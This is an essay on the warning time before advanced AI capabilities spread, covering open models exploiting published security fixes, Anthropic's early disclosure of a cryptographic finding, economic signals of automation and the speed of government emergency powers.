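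Publishing a security fix can even help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment with Firefox, a web browser whose developers publish the code of a fix before all users have received it. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. For these flaws, the time available to act was the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, however long the buffer for the model itself had been.

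Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked, and its chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. This argument is more convincing for a technology company with its own security team than for a small water utility, which might not have anyone to install the system.

### When the buffer begins inside a laboratory

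All these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so any months of internal use must be added to that lag.

Progress inside laboratories could therefore lengthen the buffer, because rivals can't study a model's answers or train their own models on them if they never see the model. But defenders gain nothing from extra time they don't know about, and an undetected theft could end it. A hospital might believe it had six months to prepare when a gang or a foreign government already had the weights.

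A case from late 2026 shows how early disclosure could work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reports Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind two new encryption standards. These standards are meant to resist quantum computers, which may one day break older kinds of encryption. The method would need a quantum computer, and it beats existing methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing, so some defenders learned of the result while the models were still unreleased.

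The response could begin quickly because officials already had a policy to speed up. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that the first of the new encryption standards dates from 2024 and that governments had set deadlines running to 2035 for the change. He quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the National Security Agency, after private disclosures from AI companies, urged agencies and businesses to upgrade at once. Even so, replacing encryption across thousands of organisations will take years.

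The public had a much more confusing experience. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumours, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, the encryption that protects online banking. Nearly two dozen cryptographers formed a group to help the world deal with possible breaks (Metz, *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*). Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the rumours. Outsiders knew something had happened in a laboratory, but they couldn't tell whether they needed to act that week or within ten years.

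This was also an easy case for disclosure because the flaw posed no immediate danger, cryptographers could check the proofs, and publication made the company look good. A company that discovered a way to triple the speed of its own research would have less to gain from telling anyone.

### Is the economy changing before the laboratories?

Warnings from deployment also have to arrive in time, which depends on whether AI changes ordinary work before it changes AI research. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett predicted that ordinary work would change first, in several disruptive waves of automation.

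Derek Thompson saw no such wave when he assessed the American economy in 2026. Economic growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

The lack of disruption is more surprising given how well the models do in tests. GDPval, a test by OpenAI, uses realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI noted in a February 2026 essay that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it while the economic effects of AI remained muted. The essay's writer tried AI agents on three tasks from his own job: rebuilding a complicated web page, writing an article and publishing one. No agent did any of them well enough to use. One copied the text of an article correctly but made up the footnotes.

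Those agents are now badly out of date, but the essay also gives a reason why better ones might not replace workers quickly. When AI takes over one task, people move to whatever it still does badly. If AI wrote better interview questions than the staff, for example, the staff would concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the interview. A worker could hand over many tasks this way and still have a job, so the change would not appear in the unemployment figures.

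Change has been much easier to see inside the laboratories. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research work by August, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. These findings challenge two parts of Erdil and Barnett's 2025 argument. They had pointed out that automating much of the programming in research had brought only marginal gains. They also expected progress to come mainly from more computing power, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration.

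The prediction hasn't failed, because it was about the full automation of research, and people still supervise Claude's work. Large job losses could still come first. The economic figures can show that there has been no general upheaval, but they are too slow and crude to show how close one is. Firms can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, and an average can hide this. A survey of how many firms use AI counts a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has automated its accounts. Productivity may rise only after firms reorganise, as it did with electric power.

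The argument may be weakest where it moves from what AI can do to what people use it for. Suppose the same model could do the work of an accountant and of an AI researcher. Its developer could give it to its researchers that afternoon, while an accounting firm would have to buy it, test it, satisfy its insurers and persuade its clients. So even if AI became capable of ordinary work first, it could still transform research first. So far, partial automation appears to be reaching research before ordinary work, which leaves less time for warnings from the wider economy than Erdil and Barnett expected.

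### Can governments move faster?

Governments can act within weeks if one official has the authority. The US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 about six weeks after its release. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a president could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry, without waiting for Congress. People who expect very fast progress have good reason to value such powers, since ordinary legislation would be too slow.

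Legislators can also pass laws before the warning. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's internal use of a dangerous model. If Congress passed it before an emergency, the 18 months in the illustration would already be over, and the response would take only as long as the Secretary needed to learn the facts and sign an order.

Legislators have to choose the trigger before they know what the emergency will look like. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the breach that inspired it. A trigger based on training compute would miss a model that became dangerous through better software. A vague trigger avoids these mistakes but gives an official broad power over companies that may have done nothing wrong.

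Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of emergency powers for this reason. They regard a measure as more extraordinary, and harder to justify, if it responds to harm that hasn't occurred, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypasses the normal process of making law. Slow procedures have given people time to correct mistaken restrictions in the past. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to share any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped with a crime. The US government also tried for years to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

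But the same procedures are a serious obstacle to resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the American government has become less able to carry out its plans because it has accumulated veto points over decades, where one body can block what others have agreed. A single objection can delay the money, the cooperation or the local work that resilience needs.

Emergency powers therefore work fastest for the measures that do least to prepare society. A government can order a model kept off the market immediately, but the order won't patch a hospital's computers or train the people who run them. It also won't affect open models already in circulation. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of dangerous models doesn't appear to cover open ones either. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other countries,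 urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed they could keep attackers from getting such abilities.

A temporary restriction and a programme of repairs would work better together than either would alone. The delay is most useful if hospitals and utilities already have the money, the staff and a list of what to fix. Otherwise, the restriction might delay a gang's attack by four months, but the same old computers would still be in use when it came.
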